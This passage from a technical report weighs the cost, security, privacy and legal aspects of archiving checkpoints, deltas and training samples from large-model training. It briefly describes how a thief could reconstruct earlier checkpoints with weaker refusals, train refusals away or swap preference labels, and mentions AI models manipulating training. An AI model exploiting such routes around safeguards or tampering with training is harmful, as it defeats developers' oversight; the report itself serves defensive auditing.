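Models of any size need file counts and recorded step numbers, and the case for saving often at the start of each stage also holds at any size, but the storage method would have to change for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. All 2,464 Pythia snapshots take less space than eight snapshots of that model. Saving its full weights every 20 steps, as Ai2 did, would produce 200 snapshots totaling 400 TB, while the archive of deltas described earlier preserves every step in 240 TB. Full copies suit a public repository, where each user wants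 one file that works on its own, but a company that controls its own software can use deltas.

Olmo also offers little evidence about long training over several rounds. Its longest reinforcement-learning run for a 32B model lasted 2,300 steps, compared with 4,000 in the hypothetical run. More importantly, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 writes in a blog post, also titled *Olmo 3*, that the institute distilled its Think and Instruct models from other open and closed models. Habits in the text used for distillation may have started in those other models, whose developers hold the relevant records. The public checkpoints therefore can't show what happens when a company trains each model on its predecessor's outputs, which is apparently how the goblin habit spread.

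A missing checkpoint is harder to replace when the weights, data and code are secret. Both reruns depended on public base weights, data and code. If a frontier company loses its early checkpoints, only its own staff can repeat the training, and they may have moved on to the next model. The company therefore has more reason than Ai2 to save enough checkpoints during the original run.

It would also have to pay for storage that open developers often get free. Hugging Face generally hosts public models at no charge, so EleutherAI and Ai2 don't pay the full cost of storing or distributing their files. Distribution can cost more than storage. AWS charges $18.63 per terabyte to move data between two US regions, and at that rate sending out 100 complete copies of Pythia would cost $28,000, enough to pay for more than seven years of Standard storage. A private archive with a handful of users would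 avoid most of that expense.

An archive is also less valuable when few people use it. Outsiders used the OLMo checkpoints to study the word "Wait", random rewards and evaluation awareness, and Ai2 didn't have to think of those questions or pay for the work. A frontier developer that keeps its checkpoints private will learn only what its own staff have time to look for. It could let outside researchers run tests on its systems without giving them the weights, though someone would still have to maintain the old models and supply the GPUs.

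## Security, privacy and legal limits on keeping everything

A developer that keeps its archive private avoids the cost of distributing it but has to guard it for as long as it exists. Someone could steal the weights, people whose data is in the samples could ask the developer to remove it, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the records. Because storage is cheap, these risks are stronger reasons to delete records than the cost of storing them.

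### Stolen snapshots

Anyone who steals a checkpoint can run the model without the monitoring that the developer applies to its own service. The finished weights can already be stolen from any machine that serves them. An archive stores more versions in more places, and it may be kept for years after the product is retired.

Checkpoints saved before or partway through post-training may help with dangerous requests that the finished model declines, because developers usually teach refusals during that stage. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition of a model includes versions with limited or no safeguards. It also lists fine-tuning attacks among the methods that safeguards should withstand, because someone with the weights can often train the refusals away. A thief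 with an early checkpoint can skip that training, but the checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model.

Deltas can't run on their own, but a thief who also has one full snapshot can use them to rebuild every later version up to the next break in the chain. If the deltas are XOR masks, the thief can also work backwards from the finished model and recover earlier versions with weaker refusals. Deltas that store only the new values of changed weights make this harder, because they don't include each weight's value before its first change. But most changes are a single rounding step, so the thief could probably still approximate the earlier versions closely. A developer that publishes its final weights gives everyone a starting point for this, and should guard the deltas as carefully as a full snapshot.

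The sample archive also needs this protection. If replay from saved samples works on larger models than those Sheng and colleagues tested, someone who steals the hypothetical run's 2.6 TB of text could copy some of the model's capabilities without taking any weights.

Small files are also easier to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 40 GB delta takes about five minutes to copy, a 2 TB snapshot 4.4 hours and the whole 240 TB weights archive 22 days. Capping the archive's outgoing traffic at 10 MB per second would increase the time to copy a snapshot to more than two days, giving staff time to respond to an alert. The cap would have little effect on auditors if they work on machines inside the same secure network.

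Old weights usually become less dangerous to lose over time, which is the best reply to the theft objection. The European Commission exempts a model from the code's security commitment once at least one publicly downloadable model has greater capabilities. It compares each version separately, so a weak early snapshot could be exempt before the finished model is. However, dangerous information in the samples may stay dangerous much longer than the weights do.

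### What protection costs

For unreleased weights, the code calls for a registry of every device and location that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and encryption with at least 256-bit security. Software may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. At least every six months, the developer must also review who has access. These measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so even an unused archive of 40 snapshots requires regular work.

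Encryption adds almost nothing to a file's size. If a machine decrypts 2 GB per second, a 2 TB snapshot takes about 17 minutes, which is short compared with the time to retrieve it from the archive. The developer should compress files before encrypting them, since encrypted data barely compresses, and record a checksum of each encrypted file so that routine checks for damage don't require the key.

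Managing the keys takes more care than choosing the encryption algorithm. Using one key for the entire archive is convenient, but a single leak would expose everything. With separate keys for snapshots, deltas and samples, a thief would need at least two to rebuild most versions. The code recommends keeping keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. A checkpoint may outlast the computer, so the developer also needs a backup of the key. The developer could split the backup among five people so that any three can restore it, which would keep the archive readable even if one or two shares were lost.

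An offline copy protects against an intruder who deletes or encrypts everything on the network. The weights archive fits on 14 LTO-9 cartridges, and reading one snapshot takes about 83 minutes once someone has fetched the tape. But one cartridge can hold nine snapshots and is easy to carry away, so offline copies need encryption too. Staff should send access logs to a separate system that the archive's administrators can't edit, because the logs are also used to check the administrators.

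Labour is likely to cost more than any of this equipment. Four weeks of security work a year, at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier, comes to $20,000, more than seven times the annual price of storing the weights archive. A company that already protects its unreleased models can spread much of that work across all of them, while a small laboratory might reasonably decide that it can't protect 40 extra snapshots.

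Anthropic has built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, but it has not published the results. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but in October it said it planned to deploy some systems in isolated environments soon. An archive should be easier to isolate than a research cluster, because few people need it and they can usually wait a day for access.

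### What the samples contain

Many post-training samples contain only synthetic maths or code. If the developer trains on customers' conversations, samples built from them can include names, medical details or trade secrets. An agent's trajectory may hold web pages, private documents or passwords that a tool returned. A model can also reproduce personal details or copyrighted passages that it memorised during pretraining, so the archive may contain them even if the developer removes sensitive text from the prompts.

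Dangerous technical content may be concentrated among the rejected samples. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse by giving it 10,000 requests for help with weapons and sampling 16 answers to each. If the model complies 5% of the time, it writes 8,000 harmful answers. A grader that catches 99% of them gives 7,920 a low score and misses 80. Keeping all the rejected samples therefore preserves nearly all the harmful answers, and the grader's scores make them easy to find. A thief could also swap the chosen and rejected labels in a preference dataset and use it to train a model to comply.

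But this objection applies to a small part of the archive. The 8,000 answers, at 20,000 tokens each, take up 640 MB, or 0.02% of the text. The developer can store them separately, delete them sooner and let fewer people read them, while keeping their scores, categories and hashes in the main archive. Investigators could still count how often the model complied at each step. They would need special permission to read the answers, and once the answers were deleted, they could no longer check whether the grader had judged them correctly.

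Customer data is harder to isolate because the developer may have promised not to keep it. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", but says extending this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse and learn from real-world use. It completed an internal review in March 2026 and later said it was changing its retention practices for certain future models. The review concerned customer use rather than training archives, but promises not to retain customer data also limit what can go into an archive. If a contract forbids retention, the simplest course is to keep that customer's data out of training.

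Keeping copyrighted text can create liability separate from any liability for training on it. In a 2025 case brought by authors against Anthropic, a US judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The case concerned downloaded books, and a court might view model outputs differently, but permission to train on a text may not include permission to archive it.

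### Erasure requests and redaction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep data about identifiable people only for as long as its stated purpose requires. Keeping data in case it becomes useful is a weak purpose. A stronger one would be to investigate faults in a model until its next two successors have been in use for six months. The law allows longer storage for scientific research if safeguards are in place, but a company's private debugging archive may not qualify.

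People can also ask a developer to erase their data, and the developer normally has one month to respond. Exceptions include some for legal obligations and legal claims. To comply, the developer has to find the data. A text search for a name is quick, but it misses misspellings and descriptions that identify someone without naming them. If each sample's record lists the source of its prompt, the developer can also find everything generated from a particular conversation. With 16 answers in each of four rounds, one conversation could lead to 64 samples.

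Deleting individual samples from tape or cold storage is awkward. A developer can instead encrypt each sample under its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including offline copies. Keys for all 32.8 million samples take up about 1 GB. The developer must also be able to delete every backup of a key, and should check that its regulator accepts this method as erasure.

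Redaction removes the sensitive text and keeps the rest of the record. An investigator can still use the score, token count, model version and filter decision to study rewards and rejection rates, but can't regrade the missing text or replay the update exactly. If the developer redacts one in every 10,000 samples at random, 56% of the hypothetical run's steps lose at least one sample, because each step has 8,192 samples. Exact replay of 50 consecutive steps then becomes practically impossible.

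Removing personal details before training avoids much of this damage, since the model is then trained on the same text that the archive keeps. Removal can't catch everything, and a later erasure request may still break replay. A weights snapshot or delta from the affected step would at least let an auditor test the resulting model. But snapshots are not automatically exempt from privacy law. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case.

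A hash can also reveal what the redaction removed. If a developer blanks out a ten-digit phone number in a sample but keeps the hash of the original, someone with the remaining text can try each of the 10 billion possible numbers until the hash matches. For an 80 KB sample, a processor that hashes 1 GB per second would need at most about nine days. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret random value into the calculation, prevents this as long as the value stays secret. Destroying the value later stops anyone from matching the hash to the original text, including a developer who wants to verify a surviving copy.

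### What the law requires developers to keep

Legislators have mostly asked developers to keep documents about their models and tests. The table lists the retention duties in the EU code and three American state laws.

| Jurisdiction | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Descriptions of the model's architecture, product integrations, evaluations and safety measures | 10 years after release |
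| EU code | Information about serious incidents | 5 years |
| California, New York and Illinois | Information that the developer redacted from documents it had to publish | 5 years |
| Illinois | The independent auditor's unredacted report | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |

None of these duties explicitly covers intermediate checkpoints or training samples. A company could delete every rejected answer and still satisfy all of them if its other documents were accurate and complete.

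The code's *Transparency Chapter* also concerns documents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Oliver and Bommasani, links the chapter's duties to the AI Act's technical documentation requirements and provides a form for the required information. According to ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General Purpose AI Code*, companies must keep previous versions of that documentation for up to 10 years. The law firm Freshfields adds that they must protect it from unintended alteration. A form that describes the training method can help an investigator interpret old samples but can't replace them.

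The code sets more detailed rules for test records. A developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. These samples show how the model behaved in a test, not what training rewarded. Since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to request information or access to models, and to order recalls. It can't recover a record that a company lawfully deleted before the request.

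The code's rules on incidents provide the strongest reason under it to keep training records. After a serious incident, the European Commission expects a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. According to the code's preamble, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the incident, and companies should have processes to document it beforehand. If the cause was a faulty reward, the evidence may be in the samples and grader records. The code does not require companies to keep these, and a company that lacks information can say so in its incident report.

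New York came closer to a detailed rule on test records. The 2025 version of its law, as described in Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, required developers, where reasonably possible, to keep enough information about their tests for outsiders to replicate the procedure. They had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Legislators then repealed that version and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose five-year retention duty covers redacted information. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the repealed rule concerned tests, so a developer could have complied without saving any training samples.

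California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. All three laws list storing a model among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, so their subject matter includes archives of powerful checkpoints. They treat theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although other resulting harm may count under a separate provision. The EU code is stricter and requires an initial report within five days when the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights.

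Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and public reports. That could include training records if the developer's framework relies on them. But it isn't a general right to inspect every sample, and the section doesn't require developers to keep samples for a future audit.

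However, a voluntary promise can become enforceable. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, New York's law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that wrote "we retain grader records for two years" into its framework would take on a legal risk that a competitor without such a promise would avoid. A retention rule would work better if it applied to every large developer, because the most careful companies would not be the only ones exposed.

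### Lawsuits and preservation orders

In American litigation, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery. Archived samples might show that a model reproduced a newspaper article or that its grader rewarded the copying. Company lawyers may therefore prefer to delete samples early, which removes the risk that they will embarrass the company or reveal a customer's secrets.

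Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, so deletion becomes risky. Under the federal rules, a judge can impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. Developers facing copyright suits may already have to preserve some training records.

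A court can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs due for deletion, including those that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already set aside. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld this decision in January 2026.

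These were logs of customers' use, not rejected samples from training, but a court could issue a similar order for training records. According to OpenAI, the order did not cover business customers with zero-data-retention agreements. A company can't preserve an output it never stored, so not recording something is a more certain protection than recording it and planning to delete it later. But then nobody has a record to use, including the company's own investigators and defence lawyers. If a plaintiff claims that a model often copies articles, an archive of randomly chosen outputs might be the best evidence that it rarely does.

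A fixed deletion schedule is the best answer to the discovery problem. Before any dispute arises, the developer decides how long to keep each kind of record, writes down why, and applies the rule automatically. When a preservation duty begins, staff suspend deletion for the relevant records and move a copy to a restricted store. The developer must still meet valid demands for records that exist, but earlier deletions under the schedule are much easier to defend than a purge that began when a complaint arrived. The software must be able to suspend deletion for one run or data source, or a narrow dispute could force the developer to keep the whole archive.

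A court order to preserve records can conflict with a person's request to erase their data. The GDPR's exception for legal claims may resolve some of these conflicts, but parties can dispute whether it covers an order from an American court. The developer can reduce the privacy harm by letting only its legal team access the records and deleting them when the duty to preserve them ends.

### Hashes and outside custody

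A developer that controls its own archive can quietly alter or remove an inconvenient record. Giving a copy to an outside custodian makes this harder. If the custodian holds the encrypted files and the developer holds the keys, neither can read the archive alone, and a thief has to breach both organisations. But the developer could still destroy the keys. Splitting them among the developer, the custodian and a third party, so that any two can restore access, would keep the archive readable even if one party refused to cooperate or lost its share.

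Even if an outside custodian holds the records, a judge can order the developer to produce any that it has the right to retrieve, and an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to subpoena the custodian. The custodian's copy also gives thieves another target. On-site inspection avoids the need for a second copy, and Illinois law already lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to copy or remove material. This protects the archive from leaks during an audit, but the developer can still delete it afterwards.

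Hashes allow outside control with less storage. At each step, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every sample, combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash, the root, remains. A custodian would need only the number of samples in each step and the roots, which take up 128 KB for all 4,000 steps. To prove later that a particular answer was among a step's 8,192 (2^13) samples, the developer provides the answer and 13 other hashes, which total 416 bytes, without revealing the other answers. If each record includes a secret random value, outsiders can't use the hashes to test guesses about those answers.

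If the developer can't produce a sample covered by the hashes, the hashes show that it is missing, but they can't alone show whether the cause was an erasure request, an accident or a cover-up. A signed deletion log with dates and reasons would help. Hashes also can't prove that the original record was complete, because a developer could leave samples out before computing the first root.

Signing outputs as the model generates them would make such omissions harder. Anthropic has begun signing all of its internal token traffic and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. The signing has caught one extremely rare, harmless integrity fault. If a developer applied the same method to training samples, an auditor could check which snapshot produced an answer, as long as both still existed. A developer that keeps only hashes has almost nothing to leak,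 but no text to search when someone asks why a model behaves as it does.

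## Retention in tiers and the total bill

Full training states are mainly useful during a run or just after it, whereas samples and grader records can help answer questions for years. The policy below therefore sorts the hypothetical run's records into four tiers instead of setting a single deletion date for the whole archive.

| Tier | Records | Size | Kept until | Storage class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
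| 1 | Starting weights, each round's final weights, all samples and grader records, configurations, hashes | 18 TB | Five years after the model retires | Deep Archive |
| 2 | Weights snapshots every 100 steps, with a delta for every step | 240 TB | The model retires | Deep Archive |
| 3 | Full training states every 50 steps | 960 TB | 13 weeks after each save | Glacier Instant Retrieval |
| 4 | Expert routing, screenshots, the 20 likeliest tokens and sandbox changes for a random 1% of samples | 15 TB | The model retires | Deep Archive |

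Tier 1 needs only five sets of weights for the four rounds, because each round starts from either the original model or the previous round's final weights. The weights take 10 TB, and the full sample record takes 8 TB. Samples with personal data or dangerous content should follow the shorter schedules described earlier.

The developer should pack the samples into one file per step. AWS bills an extra 40 KB of metadata for every file in Deep Archive, 8 KB of it at the Standard rate. With 32.8 million separate files, the metadata would cost $81 a year, almost as much as the samples themselves, and moving the files in would cost about $1,600 at $0.05 per thousand.

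*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a ledger that records the checkpoint's hash before and after every optimizer step. Another hash in the ledger covers the update but not its annotations, so it is the same for two logs of the same update even if their annotations differ. According to the paper, the ledger does not certify the training configuration, the optimizer state or the random-number state. Tier 1 therefore includes the configurations and code themselves.

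Tier 3 uses a more expensive storage class because a training cluster may have to return to an old state quickly. A standard Deep Archive retrieval can take 12 hours, during which 1,024 idle GPUs would cost $54,000. Glacier Instant Retrieval has no such wait, and reading one 12 TB state from it costs $335. AWS bills for at least 90 days in this class, so deleting a state after three weeks would save nothing.

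### The combined bill

The five-year figures assume that the model stays in use throughout. They cover storing a second copy of tiers 1 and 2 in another AWS region, and reading all the samples and seven 100-step stretches of weights for one audit a year. Staff time is four weeks to set up the archive and four weeks a year of security work, at $5,000 a week.

| Item | First year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
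| Tier 1 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Tier 2 | $2,650 | $13,280 |
| Tier 3 | $10,730 | $10,730 |
| Tier 4 | $170 | $850 |
| Second copy of tiers 1 and 2, including transfer | $7,660 | $19,080 |
| Retrieval for one audit a year | $1,190 | $5,940 |
| **Storage and retrieval** | **$22,600** | **$50,880** |
| GPU time lost while saving full states | $10,200 | $10,200 |
| Staff | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$72,800** | **$181,080** |

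The run costs about $6 million in GPU time. Storage and retrieval over five years add 0.85% to that, and the total bill adds 3%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ai2 uses for its own estimates, the run would cost $2.7 million and the total bill would be about 6% of that.

For a real run, Ai2's extension of Olmo 3 Think 32B, the GPU bill was $226,000. Under the same rules for spacing, copies and storage classes, keeping the weights and full states from its 1,550 extra steps would cost about $250 in the first year, or 0.1% of that bill, before samples and staff. The share is so small partly because the model is about 30 times smaller than the hypothetical one. Staff time doesn't shrink in the same way, and four weeks of it would cost 80 times as much as the storage.

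The next table compares the tiered policy with three simpler ones. All four include a second copy, though the tiered policy copies only tiers 1 and 2. The comparison leaves out audits, staff and the time spent saving data.

| Policy | First year | Five years | Five years as a share of GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | $80 | $260 | 0.004% |
| Four tiers | $21,400 | $44,900 | 0.75% |
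| Full weights at every step | $326,000 | $1.03 million | 17% |
| Full training states at every step | $1.96 million | $6.2 million | 103% |

Keeping two copies of every full state for five years would cost $6.2 million, more than the run itself. The benefit would be very small, since the same money would pay for about 160 average rebuilds from 80 states saved at 50-step intervals. Keeping those 80 states in Deep Archive for five years would cost $53,000.

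The second copy is the largest storage cost over five years, and disk failure is a poor reason to buy it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* gives a design durability of 99.999999999%, with the data spread over several sites. If that figure is per file and per year, an archive of about 4,000 files would lose one every 25 million years on average. Mistakes, a malicious administrator and a locked account are much more likely causes of loss. AWS's Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a set period, would protect the first copy from most mistakes. A developer could still comply with erasure requests by destroying the encryption keys to individual samples.

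A copy with another company is the better protection against a locked account. nOps' *Google Cloud Storage Pricing 2026* lists Google Cloud's archive class at $0.0012 per gigabyte a month in US regions. Transferring the data costs more than storing it. Sending out tiers 1 and 2 would cost about $21,600 at the $0.09 per gigabyte in one of AWS's examples. Sending only tier 1 would cost $1,500, plus roughly $250 a year for storage, and would protect the records that are hardest to replace.

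### What changes the total most

| Change | Effect on the five-year total |
|---|---|
| One full-time engineer instead of four weeks a year | +$1.2 million |
| S3 Standard for everything now in Deep Archive | +$620,000 |
| Training stalls for 20 seconds while the software makes each delta | +$100,000 |
| Full states every 10 steps | +$84,000 |
| Bulky extras for every sample | +$84,000 |
| All AWS charges double | +$51,000 |
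| Deltas twice as large | +$24,000 |
| Samples twice as long | +$3,000 |
| Model retires after two years | −$16,000 |

Staff time and storage class affect the total bill far more than the size of the run's output does. Sample length, the least certain figure in the running example, has almost no effect. The volume discount also changes little. According to Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, the Standard rate falls only from $0.023 to $0.021 per gigabyte above 500 TB.

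The table excludes the cost of reading the archive with a language model because that cost varies widely. Even at the lowest price assumed earlier, one pass over all the text would cost more than five years of storage and retrieval.

Retrieval fees, which have a reputation for surprising archive storage customers, are a minor concern for this archive because an audit reads less than a fifth of the data and can use the cheaper bulk rate. Rojas (2026) points out in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* that retrieving data from Deep Archive once at the standard rate costs as much as storing it for 20 months. Even if each retrieval includes the cost of keeping temporary copies for a month, the developer would have to read the entire archive about every five weeks before Standard storage became cheaper.

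A five-year forecast of storage prices is harder to defend. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that SSDs and hard drives had both doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reported that NetApp, a large storage vendor, had raised the price of its hard-drive systems by up to 40%. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (2026), the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud expects memory and storage costs to keep pushing up cloud prices in 2027 and 2028 and hopes for a return to normal in 2029. Even if AWS doubled all its charges for the full five years, the archive would cost less than 4% of the run's GPU bill.

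### How to space the saves

Tier 2 keeps the weights of every step, so the spacing between saves matters mainly for full states and for developers who don't store deltas. Suppose a developer can keep 20 saves from a round of 1,000 steps.

| Rule | Steps saved | Questions it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Every 50 steps | What happened within the first 50 steps? Did a fault come and go between two saves? |
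| Dense early | 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, plus every 100 steps | When exactly did a late grader exploit begin? |
| Triggered | The 20 steps with the most unusual measurements | When did a slow drift begin? Did anything happen that the measurements don't register? |

Even spacing has a 60% chance of catching a fault that lasts 30 steps. The dense-early rule has a 30% chance late in the round, because it saves half as often there. But its early checkpoints would let an auditor follow a change like the onset of evaluation awareness, which one outside group looked for in the first 100 steps of Olmo's fine-tuning.

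A triggered rule needs a definition of "unusual". Xia and colleagues score each step on two measurements, the change in loss and the size of the update. For each, the score is

|value − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

and the two scores are added. If updates have a median size of 0.080 and typically differ from it by 0.002, an update of 0.095 scores about 5. The factor of 1.4826 makes the scale comparable to a standard deviation, and the medians keep a few extreme steps from distorting it.

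The score helps little with skipped updates, but when someone had altered the learning rate, choosing steps by score rather than at random cut the median audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. These figures somewhat overstate the savings in practice, because Xia and colleagues used the known positions of the faults to work out how many steps to check, which a developer looking for an unknown fault can't do.

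Triggered saving also tends to capture full states too late, because the training that causes a measurement to jump has already happened by the time it jumps, and the most useful state is usually the one from before the jump. A trigger is therefore better for deciding which existing states to keep than for deciding when to save. The policy here spaces tier 3 states evenly. A developer that expects rapid early change could add states at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on in each round, which would raise the cost of tier 3 by half, or about $5,400.

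### Events that extend retention

| Event | Records to hold | Hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or grader bug | Full states from the last one before the bug to the first one after the fix | Staff have counted the affected updates and repaired or accepted the model |
| Jump in a safety measure | Full states on both sides of the jump | Staff have found the cause, or the model retires |
| Serious incident | Everything that remains from the model and its ancestors | One year after the investigation closes |
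| Model generates training data for a successor | Tiers 1 and 2 | The successor's records in the same tier expire |

The developer should define what counts as a jump before training begins, so that the definition is settled before any states are due for deletion. On a test with 500 prompts and a score near 50%, two models' scores need to differ by about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing all 80 full states at that threshold would produce about four false alarms. Moving two states to Deep Archive costs $266 a year, so false alarms are cheap and the threshold can be loose.

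A hold should start automatically when someone files a bug or incident report, and only a named person should be able to release it. Otherwise the team that made the mistake could let the evidence expire by doing nothing.

Developers will discover many incidents after tier 3 has expired. OpenAI first measured its models' goblin habit more than five months before it published the cause, and a 13-week limit would have deleted every full state by then. Moving every tenth state to Deep Archive when the 13 weeks end would leave eight states and cost about $1,060 a year. With the saved samples and a deterministic trainer, an investigator could rebuild any step for about $63,000 on average. Keeping these states is sensible for a developer that expects to test causes experimentally, such as by repeating part of training without a suspect group of samples.

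### Why a parent should outlast its descendants

Suppose model A retires in 2029 and its tier 1 records expire in 2034. Before it retired, A generated training data for model B, which then generated training data for model C. In 2035, users notice an odd habit in C, and the developer traces it to the samples A generated for B. Without A's weights and prompts, nobody can test whether A already had the habit or B's filter selected for it.

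A model's records should therefore be kept until its own expiry date or the latest expiry date of any model that started from its weights or trained on its outputs, whichever is later. This requires the archive's index to list every model's parents, including models that only graded or filtered its training data.

The drawback is that a successful line of models may never end, in which case its oldest records would never expire. The storage cost is tolerable. If a developer released one model like the hypothetical one every year, ten years of tier 1 records would take up 180 TB and cost about $2,000 a year for one copy. Keeping tier 2 as well would bring the total to about $28,500 a year. A reasonable compromise is to let every descendant extend the retention period for tier 1, but only direct children extend it for tier 2.

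Privacy law is a harder constraint, since waiting for the last descendant model to retire is a weak reason to hold someone's personal data for 15 years. Samples with personal data should expire on their own date, regardless of how long the rest are kept. The rule also can't preserve models outside the company, so a developer that trains on another company's outputs can keep the text it received but not the model that generated it.

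### What developers say they keep

The most relevant public goal is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which aims for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all the company's critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and for AI systems that search those records for problems. The company wants to detect theft, sabotage, and manipulation of training by insiders, outside attackers or AI models. Anthropic kept the goal when it revised the roadmap on 19 October 2026, but the updates published up to then reported no progress on it.

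It is also unclear whether the goal covers checkpoints and rejected samples, because a record of development activity could be just a log of who started which run and changed which file. The public roadmap gives no retention periods. Anthropic says it removed some details from the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers, so the full version, which its employees and board can read, may be more specific.

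Other developers' retention practices are best treated as unknown. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It compares matters such as the capability levels at which a company must add protections. A company with a detailed policy of this kind could still delete its samples every week, or keep them all without announcing it. OpenAI's scan of its earlier training runs shows that it had kept some records from them, but not how much it keeps or for how long.

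### Keeping everything or keeping little

People who want to keep everything argue that nobody can predict the next question. OpenAI had no reason to save samples for counting goblins, and a developer that keeps only what it expects to need will have records only of the faults it already knows about. Those who would keep little point out that most of an archive will never be opened. Anthropic's routine review of its training data found nothing that its existing checks had missed, and every stored record is one more thing that a thief could steal or that a plaintiff or regulator could request.

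Both sides can accept the storage prices above. They disagree about how likely someone is to need the records, how much staff time keeping them takes, and how much harm a leak would cause.

Repeating one round of the hypothetical run would cost about $1.5 million, so the archive would be worth its five-year cost of $181,000 if it had more than a 12% chance of sparing the developer one such repeat. If the developer hired a full-time engineer to look after the archive, the cost would be about $1.4 million and the chance would have to be above 90%. This calculation leaves out the benefit of finding a dangerous fault sooner, which may be much larger than the GPU bill. It also assumes that a repeat would answer the developer's question, which it often wouldn't if the question were about a rare sample or a particular grader decision.

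Exposure is the least certain of the three and can outweigh the others. Suppose a theft from the archive would do $100 million of damage. If keeping the archive raises the chance of a theft by 0.1 percentage points a year, the expected loss over five years is $500,000, nearly three times the cost of the policy. If it raises the chance by 0.001 percentage points, the expected loss is $5,000. Nobody has published evidence that would let a developer choose between these figures.

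Exposure differs by tier, however. Tier 2 contains thousands of usable versions of the model, some with weaker refusals than the finished product, so a developer that can't guard them should drop this tier first. It would lose the ability to test the model at most steps, but it could still read every sample, check what the grader rewarded, and question the model saved at the end of each round. The text in tier 1 also needs careful access rules, but a developer can separate its most sensitive parts and delete them early, which it can't do with a set of weights.
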